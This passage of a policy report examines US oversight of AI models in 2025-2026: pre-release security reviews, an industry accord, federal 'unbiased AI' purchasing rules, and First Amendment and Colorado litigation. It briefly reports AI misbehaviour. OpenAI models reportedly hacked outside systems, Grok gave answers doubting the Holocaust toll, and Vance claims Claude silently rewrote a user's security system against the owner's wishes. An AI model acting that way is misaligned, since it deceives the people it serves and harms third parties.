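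By September the largest companies had read the unpublished framework, but most open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run, had not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for its release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that it had not been released. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments.

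The June order classifies the benchmark, which makes sense because a list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would be useful to hackers. But it doesn't require the framework to be classified, and the framework should mostly describe procedure. The White House could publish the steps, the time limits and the developer's rights without revealing any test questions.

### The accord and order of 29 September, and the months after

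On 29 September Trump signed two further documents. One was an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Each company is to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The signatories added that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

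As written, the accord gives officials less leverage than the June review does, because the auditors report to the company's board, not to the NSA. Trump's oversight committee could change that, depending on what it can demand.

The other document, the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has nothing to do with testing. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order applies only to the government's own wording, so a chatbot may still call itself an AI. Although Trump has labelled people who keep the old term "the enemy", as Giella (2026) reported in December in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion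 among federal agencies*, this hostile label is not a rule.

In October a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took charge of AI policy questions. Its two leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The chairman already has power over AI developers because the commission can investigate companies for deceptive or unfair conduct. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

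The task force began work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable, which should end in February 2027. It told AI companies to police themselves and report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Giella reported that the task force had also announced guidance on AI compliance by early December.

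### The case for review

The main reason for a trusted-partner stage is to give defenders a head start with models that can find flaws in software. If rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities (the order's own examples) get such a model a few weeks before criminals do, they can look for the flaws in their systems and fix them. If everyone gets it on the same day, defenders have to fix every flaw before attackers find one. This reason doesn't depend on what chatbots say about politics.

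The administration gives much the same account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, presents it as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI. In a social media post that Newsday quoted, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and described such oversight as overreach.

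Some supporters of review think the order is too weak. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants to make review mandatory. He had introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to have the Energy Department run it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, argued that voluntary reviews can't deal with models like Mythos, according to Roll Call (2026). The Congressional Research Service also noted that a major developer could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find a serious risk. Events later in the year weakened the argument that companies can always judge their own models. OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, and Basu cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

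The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it disagrees with the administration about who should decide, under what rules, and whether anyone can check the decision.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

Three think tanks that seldom agree have all described the system as a form of licensing: the liberal Center for American Progress, the libertarian Cato Institute, where Londoño works, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, says its writer predicted at the signing that the order would produce "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

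They start from the fact that the government can stop a release with laws that Congress passed for other purposes, and that it showed with Fable that it was willing to do so without notice. They conclude that a sensible company will ask officials before releasing its next model and wait if told to, so it will need permission in practice, whatever section 3 may promise.

The argument is weak on how companies respond, because the evidence is a single case. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 two weeks after the action against Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress is certain that the company had taken note of that action. It probably had, though it might also have agreed to the delay because it shared the security concern or wanted good relations with a large customer. Still, Altman's "bad news" remark makes it hard to believe that the company would have chosen the delay itself.

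The critics are less convincing when they describe the Fable controls as punishment for refusing to cooperate. Londoño concludes that companies that don't submit to the tests will probably face retaliation, but he also reports Anthropic's claim that it had tested the model with officials and received their assurances. If that claim is true, Anthropic cooperated and faced the controls anyway. This would make the system less predictable than licensing, because a company knows whether it has a licence.

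Londoño makes a similar comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. He dislikes the FDA's process and doesn't want it copied for AI. But the FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress can oversee it. He finds none of these constraints in the White House's approach, which he considers in some ways worse than formal licensing.

### Why critics see a danger to speech

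American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a requirement of government permission before something may be published. Delaying a model's release on security grounds isn't censorship merely because the model produces text. But critics fear that officials could use the delay to get the developer to change what the model writes, and that nobody outside would find out.

Secret criteria make this possible because a developer that doesn't know the standard can't distinguish a security finding from a pretext. Suppose officials hold a model for three weeks and tell its developer that the problem is hacking. If the standard were published, the developer could check the model's results against it to see whether the explanation was true. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, even the administration didn't seem to know in June what would satisfy it, and an official without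 a fixed standard can easily add a new demand.

A company that agrees to wait cannot appeal, because it has received no formal refusal for a court to review. It also has little reason to complain in public, since it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

Unlike the drugs that the FDA reviews, a chatbot answers questions about the president, and Londoño considers the risk of retaliation particularly high for products that create expressive content. A month's delay can be expensive for a company whose rivals are releasing new models, while a political change to the system prompt costs almost nothing. A company facing such a delay could well make the change, and its users would notice only if they happened to compare answers.

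These criticisms concern what the government could do with its power to review models. None of these critics reports a political or content criterion in the review, and neither the June order nor the Congressional Research Service's account of it contains one. Officials consistently gave cybersecurity as their reason. The Center for American Progress writes that it is "easy to imagine" the administration secretly demanding changes to content as a condition of release. It cites the order against "woke AI", officials' efforts to punish critics, and the Pentagon's court fight with Anthropic at the time. These are reasons to suspect a motive, but not evidence that the administration made such a demand. The Center also gives an openly hypothetical example in which the Republican National Committee becomes a trusted partner before an election and the Democratic National Committee doesn't, but this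 concerns access to models, not their answers.

The three questions for any claim of government control have mixed answers here. Officials clearly had leverage, far more than Biden's AI Safety Institute did. Outputs changed in one case, because Fable returned with tighter safeguards. It now hands some requests to a weaker model, and some of these are probably lawful, such as a security researcher's questions about a flaw. But limiting help with hacking favours no political side, and no one has reported that officials sought to change the opinions models express. The claim therefore fails for now because it lacks an example, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick's charge against the Biden-era institute did.

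The framework is unpublished, so it could contain a content rule, although the companies that have read it would then have to keep quiet about it. A researcher who had saved Fable's answers to mirrored political prompts before 12 June could check for changes without the White House's help by running the same prompts on the version that came back. A shift wouldn't prove that officials had asked for it, since Anthropic changed the model in other ways, but it would show what to investigate. Unchanged answers would be fairly good evidence that the negotiations didn't affect how the model handles politics.

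### Safeguards

Most of the critics' proposals would let the government keep some power to delay a dangerous model's release but set rules for using that power. The June order already includes parts of a few of these proposals.

| Safeguard | Who proposes it | Position under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Londoño; the left-right coalition | Classified benchmark; framework unpublished as of mid-October |
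| Deadlines | Center for American Progress, which wants restrictions to be temporary | At most 30 days before partners get the model; no limit before public release |
| Stated reasons | Londoño; Center for American Progress | No duty to give any |
| Appeal or judicial review | Londoño; Center for American Progress | No enforceable rights |
| Override by Congress | Center for American Progress | No provision |
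| Limits on what officials may test | Londoño, who wants rules only for significant risks | Cyber ability decides which models count; limits on the use of access are left to the framework |

Published standards would help developers most, but they aren't enough on their own, because part of any test of hacking ability has to stay secret. Deadlines make improper requests easier to refuse, because a company that knows a hold will end in 30 days can wait, whereas one that faces an open-ended hold may give in. Neither measure would expose an improper request. That would require officials to put their reasons in writing and a judge to be able to read them, in a closed hearing if necessary. Without written reasons, judicial review would achieve little, since the government could give the court whatever explanation sounded best after the fact.

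An override by Congress seems the weakest protection for speech, because Congress acts slowly and a majority from the president's party may like the change he asked for.

Congress could deal with the speech problem most directly by limiting what officials may test. It could confine reviewers to listed dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and forbid them to score, record or discuss a model's answers on political subjects. This wouldn't weaken security testing, because evaluators can find out whether a model can break into a power station without asking for its view of the president. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to strengthen the order, argued for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith" in AI's high-stakes outputs. The same standard would suit the reviewers, who could log every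 prompt they run and have an inspector with a security clearance check the log for political questions.

All these rules would be firmest in a statute, which both Londoño and the Center for American Progress want. But Hawley's bill would make a voluntary review mandatory, and a future Congress could widen the list of things to test. The Congressional Research Service already cites one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require some AI systems to be evaluated before use. That bill covers discrimination, where fairness is much harder to separate from political opinion than it is in hacking. Blackburn, whose own draft would have AI platforms promote "viewpoint diversity", co-sponsors Hawley's bill. If Congress passed both, the law would contain a mandatory review and a political standard, and only a clear limit on the reviewers would keep them from using the review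 to enforce the standard.

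## US federal purchasing rules on political bias

Blackburn's viewpoint rule is only a draft, but the federal government already applies a political standard to the language models it buys. Trump set that standard in Executive Order 14319, the order against "woke AI" that he signed on 23 July 2025. The White House budget office turned it into contract requirements that December, and agencies then wrote their own clauses. The wording changed at almost every step, and the clause that the government's main purchasing agency issued in autumn 2026 is much milder than the order.

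### From the order to the contract

The order allows agencies to buy only models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and express uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to work as a nonpartisan tool and not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

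The neutrality principle, as published in the Federal Register, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this part of the rule by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results, so it is partly a labelling rule. A company that had trained its model to favour lower taxes would have a better defence if it had disclosed this, although the model would still have to qualify as a nonpartisan tool.

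The Office of Management and Budget issued its instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), repeats the two principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI". It bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to hand over information, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

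Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary that usually covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, as a chatbot for the public might. The optional items include the system prompt, the kinds of answer that filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests, for which the memo suggests mirrored prompts. Agencies may also ask about training done abroad and about changes made to satisfy any government other than the US federal government, which would include California and the European Union. Because all this is optional, an agency can buy a model without seeing its system prompt or any results from tests for political lean.

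Vendors can usually keep their most sensitive technical data, such as model weights, because the memo discourages agencies from demanding it where they can avoid doing so. Several uses are exempt altogether:

- national security systems, although the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable
- models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence, which it should still check before use
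- AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration

For models that an agency builds itself, and for image and voice generators, the agency decides whether the requirements should apply.

By 11 March 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing policies to require the principles in contracts for language models and to let staff report answers that broke them. The deadline did not require changes to any model. Agencies had to include the terms in new solicitations from the day of the memo, but they had to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director renews it.

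Agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. If an agency terminates a contract after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the order requires the vendor to pay the cost of removing the model from government systems ("decommissioning costs").

### What the agencies wrote

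The Department of Energy missed the March deadline by about eight weeks. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), is dated 8 May and contains a clause that is stricter than the order in one respect. The order forbids developers to build in partisan judgments on purpose, while the clause requires that a model's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. The clause has no exception for judgments that the vendor discloses. Read literally, it conflicts with truth-seeking, because an accurate answer about vaccines or the age of the Earth disadvantages somebody's viewpoint.

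The clause also requires vendors to test for ideological bias, with mirrored prompts where feasible, and to correct at their own expense any systematic bias that the government finds. Vendors must give written notice before they change training sources, safety policies or moderation settings in ways likely to affect neutrality. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the vendor's performance history, which matters in later bids. For now, the letter excludes the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

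The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more because it negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and restored the reference to "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" that the budget office had cut. It would have let the government test models with its own benchmarks without showing vendors the questions, the data or the method. It would also have barred models from refusing government requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

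GSA published a new draft in June after industry protests. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft protected trade secrets, limited what a vendor would pay for removal, and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. But it kept the principles, which *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists among the main complaints of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies.

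GSA issued the clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final version dropped most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. A vendor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. The government can still test the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend it at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts in November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A formal rulemaking with public comment is to follow, so the wording may change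 again.

| Text | Date | Requirement on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "dogmas such as DEI"; no deliberate partisan judgments unless the user requests or can see them |
| Office of Management and Budget memo | December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" |
| GSA first draft | March 2026 | DEI named again; no exception for judgments the user can see |
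| Department of Energy clause | May 2026 | Default answers favour no party, ideology or viewpoint, whatever the intention |
| GSA clause as issued, reported by Will | September 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity; tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |

GSA also capped the vendor's bill for removal at 25% of the value of the affected purchase order. The cap makes the executive order's most distinctive penalty trivial at the prices some companies have charged. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, according to Hickok, so the most it could owe on an order that size is about ten cents. Companies presumably offer such prices to win better-paid federal work later, so they have more to fear from a bad performance record than from the removal bill.

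### Effects on contracts and models

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Two weeks after the March deadline, Hickok wrote that the administration had done nothing to apply them.

The government's best-known break with an AI vendor was over what the government could do with the model, not over a left-leaning chatbot. Early in 2026 it ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company's dispute with the Defense Department. That dispute reportedly began when the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", according to another law firm's summary, Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

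It is also hard to attribute changes in any model to the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, after the order and before the memo, and they may have done so partly to keep federal customers. But Anthropic began working on even-handedness in early 2024, so the order can't have prompted that work.

A company could also adjust only the model it sells to the government, which would change the answers that officials see but leave the public chatbot the same. Hickok notes that the public has no insight into such government versions. A federal employee with access to both could compare them with mirrored prompts. The Energy Department's clause could also create a written record, because the vendor must announce relevant changes in writing and the department may issue written notices of non-compliance. Members of Congress who suspect political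 pressure could ask for those notices.

### The case for the rules

The administration bases its case on the government's role as a customer. In the order, Trump argues that Americans will increasingly depend on AI to learn and find information, that an ideology built into a model can make its answers less accurate, and that the government should therefore not spend public money on such a model. One of his examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. If that account is right, the model treated people unequally by race, and any customer would have reason to complain.

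The argument for political neutrality is strongest for chatbots that deal with the public. A benefits office has to serve people who voted for the president and people who didn't, and a chatbot that favoured either side would do that job badly. The order also required the budget office to allow for technical limits and let vendors comply in different ways, which the memo largely does.

### Objections

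Most critics accept the aim but object to the standard. In August 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other advocacy groups urged GSA to remove the principles from its draft (EPIC, 2026). They argued that the draft did not explain how developers should measure terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity". If the government writes its own benchmarks for an undefined standard, it can decide afterwards who has failed, and cautious vendors may adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in power.

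GSA met part of this objection in the final clause. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026) and said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less satisfied. She supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears it could become code for content that officials dislike. Her concern is reasonable. If a model were asked how a tax credit works and added that the credit reduces child poverty, officials could disagree about whether the addition was a relevant fact or ideology.

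The order also supports the objection that the administration is presenting its own politics as neutrality. It names only DEI as a dogma and counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. It has no matching list of conservative ideas. Researchers disagree about how much unconscious bias explains, and a truth-seeking model would have to describe that disagreement. Under the order's definition, a model that gave the idea much credit might look ideological. The budget office's memo improved the standard by leaving DEI out, but it can't amend the order, which remains in force.

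Hickok makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the government checks too little. An earlier memo on AI purchases called for independent evaluation, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it and relies on scores that vendors supply. It also doesn't address whether such scores can show neutrality. Vendors decide how much detail to put in their model cards, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Complaints from users usually go to the vendor, who has an interest in dismissing them.

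These two criticisms are hard to address together. The standard means little if vendors test their own models, but letting officials test them with secret questions would give those officials a private means of political pressure. Publishing the questions would reduce that risk but let companies train their models to pass. An outside evaluator who kept some questions secret and published the method would avoid the worst of both problems, but neither the memo nor GSA's clause, as reported, requires one.

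The rules are weakest on existing contracts. By March 2026 the government already had agreements with most of the large developers, and Hickok calls the phrase "to the extent practicable" a massive loophole. Her main example is Grok. Her organisation and others sent the budget office a complaint citing answers that alleged a "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. She says the administration kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. She was a party to the complaint, so she isn't neutral, but false claims about the Holocaust plainly violate a rule that puts historical accuracy first. If the administration enforced the rule only against left-leaning models, it would be using the rule as a political weapon.

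The rules meet part of the test for government control of AI speech, whether or not such purchasing conditions are constitutional. Officials openly sought a change in lawful answers, and the order's choice of examples shows that some opinions bothered them more than others. They also had leverage, but only over companies that want federal business, and much of it depends on future contracts. The test also requires a model whose answers changed because of the rules, and none has been identified.

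### Pressure without a contract

Officials can also pressure companies they don't buy from. In July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed his order, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which chatbots ranked the last five presidents by their record on antisemitism. He complained that chatbots had put Trump last, suggested that such answers might break the state's law against deceptive business practices, and demanded internal documents.

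This is a clearer case of viewpoint discrimination than anything in the purchasing rules, because Bailey objected to an unfavourable opinion of one politician. His legal theory was that companies mislead customers if they present a chatbot as a source of unbiased facts and then skew its answers. That theory might work for a false statement about a law Trump signed, but it works badly for a ranking because no set of facts can prove a ranking right or wrong. Bailey also had leverage, since an attorney general can investigate and sue companies. A researcher would need rankings saved from before July 2025 to find out whether his letters had any effect. A company might also have responded by making its chatbot decline to rank presidents, which a user would probably take for ordinary caution.

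Vice President JD Vance made a much broader accusation on 1 December 2026, in a speech at Samford University in Alabama. He said the creators of virtually every powerful model, with the "possible exception" of Elon Musk, are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He predicted that without accountability they would build that worldview into every answer, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). As an example, he said Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender.

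The default left lean that Törnberg and Schimmel measured gives Vance some support, but it doesn't show that the founders' beliefs caused the lean. His example can't be assessed without knowing what the homeowner had asked for and whether Claude made the change without saying so. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a comparison of the coverage, found that news reports repeated the story without further detail. If Claude did make the change without saying so, the homeowner has a serious complaint, though it is about a tool not doing what its owner wanted and only indirectly about politics.

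Musk's exemption drew the sharpest criticism. In *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) called Musk "the one guy who's been caught doing it", and the complaints about Grok partly support that charge. If it is wrong for owners to impose their worldview on a chatbot, Vance can't sensibly excuse an owner because he likes that owner's worldview.

How much the prediction about every answer matters depends partly on how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published seven weeks before the speech, reported on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Most answers therefore offer little room for a political lean. Still, 5.75%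 of a popular chatbot's traffic is a great many conversations, and the security system would not have counted as political.

Vance's speech alone is closer to criticism than to informal pressure, because in the reported remarks he did not threaten a company or demand a particular answer. Anthropic could still take it as a warning, since the administration had forced two of its models off the market six months earlier. Vance called for a law, saying that unless Congress protects free speech in the age of AI, the next Democratic president will preside over "the worst censorship problem" in American history, a remark that Semblen credits to Breitbart. Stopping officials of either party from dictating a chatbot's opinions would address that concern, but a law against progressive worldviews in AI would give that same president an existing power to decide which worldviews AI may express.

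## What American free-speech law lets governments require

The purchasing rules, letters like Bailey's, and any law of the kind Vance wants must all satisfy the First Amendment. The amendment restricts federal and state governments but not private companies, so xAI and Anthropic may give their chatbots whatever politics they like. If an official tries to change those politics, a court has to decide whether a chatbot's answers are speech, whose speech they are, and what kind of government action is at issue.

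### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

The best precedent for a free-speech claim by the company that built the model is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes editorial choices, much as a newspaper does, when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. A state can't override those choices merely because it wants a better balance of views. The Court sent both cases back for fuller analysis, so it didn't finally strike down either law.

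xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Colorado, extends this reasoning to language models. The company describes its decisions about training and the system prompt as editorial. One of Grok's published instructions is not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they are well substantiated. That is an editorial choice in the ordinary sense. The argument is weaker for answers that nobody at the company planned, such as Grok's opinion on a zoning dispute in a small town. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*. She joined the majority, but wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves it to an AI to decide which posts are hateful.

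The user may have a better claim. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, but doesn't give the model rights of its own. They want to require government approval before advanced models are released, a policy that this conclusion doesn't obviously help. A woman who has Claude draft a speech against a tax rise has the same right to deliver it as if she had written it herself. She also has a claim as a reader, because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information since the 1960s.

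A chatbot's output might not count as anyone's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, said she was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The case, then at an early stage, concerned a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI.

The Supreme Court has not decided the question. xAI's lawsuit over a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images could have produced a ruling. But according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to block the ban in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the company's free-speech argument was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed.

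Courts will probably protect most political answers under some legal theory, since otherwise a state could ban AI-written criticism of its governor. If they adopt xAI's theory, it will protect xAI's rivals too. The developer of a left-leaning chatbot would keep its editorial rights, just as a partisan newspaper does. Blackburn's viewpoint-diversity proposal would then have much the same problem as the Florida and Texas laws.

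### How the test depends on the government's act

| Act | What a court asks | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or content rule | Does it target an opinion? If so, it almost always fails. If it targets a subject, does the state have a compelling reason and no narrower means? | A ban on answers that favour higher taxes |
| Licence | Are there clear criteria, a short deadline and prompt review by a court? | Mandatory approval before a model's release |
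| Compelled disclosure | Is the information purely factual and uncontroversial? | A duty to publish the system prompt |
| Purchase | Does the government's need to get its work done outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking? | Neutrality terms in a contract |
| Threat | Would a reasonable person hear a threat of punishment meant to suppress speech? | An official's letter about a chatbot's opinions |

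The rules on licences come largely from a 1965 case about film censors in Maryland. Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval system for AI models could satisfy those rules. They are less confident about classifying AI research, which would require the government to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

In the closest software case, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that the program was speech, but Mark and Scher note that the litigation produced no binding precedent. Anthropic could have tried a similar argument against the export controls on Fable, but the dispute ended in private negotiations. The review process set up in June 2026 is formally voluntary, so a developer objecting to it would first have to show that a request to wait was really an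 order.

Whether a government can require a disclosure depends a lot on how much judgment the disclosure involves. A company can publish its system prompt by releasing an existing document, but reporting on disputed concepts requires it to make judgments. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A state that made AI companies publish an "ideological bias" score could run into the same objection, because the score would depend on the state's idea of the political centre.

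The leading case on threats is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy, and had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations in return. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not use their power to punish or suppress views they dislike. The Court assumed that the allegations were true without deciding whether they were. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts commonly look at the official's wording and authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

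Bailey's letters look bad on this test because he had the power to sue and hinted that the companies had broken the law. Vance's speech looks much better because it reportedly contained no threat.

A coercion case can still fail if the plaintiffs can't prove that the pressure had any effect. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the lawsuit over the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies, Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs had to link a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to the suppression of a particular plaintiff's posts on a particular topic. They couldn't, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts.

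This would be even harder to prove for a chatbot, because someone whose post disappears at least knows what was removed and roughly when. The majority also rejected a broad right for listeners to sue without a specific connection to the silenced speaker, and a chatbot user is mostly a listener. The developer could sue more easily, if it were willing. No court has settled how *Murthy* applies to someone who claims the government changed a model's answers.

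### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers had to disclose known risks and take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group". Each violation could cost $20,000. The law exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

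On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It warned that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

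A loan example illustrates the worry about false results. Suppose that 8% of past borrowers in one district defaulted, compared with 5% elsewhere, and that most people in that district are Black. A model that uses these figures will rate the district's residents as riskier. If the developer alters the model to treat the district's default rate as 5%, its estimates become less accurate. But the law didn't require anyone to publish a false default rate. A lender could ignore the district and look at each applicant's own payment record, which is also more informative about someone who has never missed a payment.

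xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its free-speech argument is that the law compelled it to change Grok's answers to fit Colorado's views on race. Since people use one general model for many purposes, a change made for employers who screen résumés could also affect answers to political questions. That is the complaint's strongest point. Some of its evidence of rivals' bias is less impressive. In one test, a blogger asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to fill up the car. Only Grok answered that he should drive, and xAI attributes the others' mistake to "eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that they didn't notice that he needed the car there.

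The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Its own complaint relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The diversity exemption is more vulnerable to that claim than to xAI's, because the state allowed unequal treatment to pursue diversity and forbade it for other purposes, but didn't order companies to pursue diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* quotes Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, accusing the state of trying to "coerce our nation's technological innovators" into advancing a far-left worldview.

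The law's supporters saw it as ordinary civil-rights protection. News From The States' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* describes it as anti-discrimination guardrails for businesses that use AI in important decisions. The word "unlawful" in the definition supports their view, since it seems to limit the duty to discrimination that other laws already forbid. A 1973 Supreme Court ruling also supports it. The Court let Pittsburgh stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women, because the hiring discrimination behind them was illegal. A decision to refuse someone a loan isn't protected merely because software expresses it in words. On this view, xAI could object only if the state used the law against Grok's opinions rather than its part in such decisions.

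No court had resolved this by the time Colorado gave up the law. Its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had stated reservations when he signed it, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, had called it "really problematic". xAI, Weiser and the Justice Department jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines, and a magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

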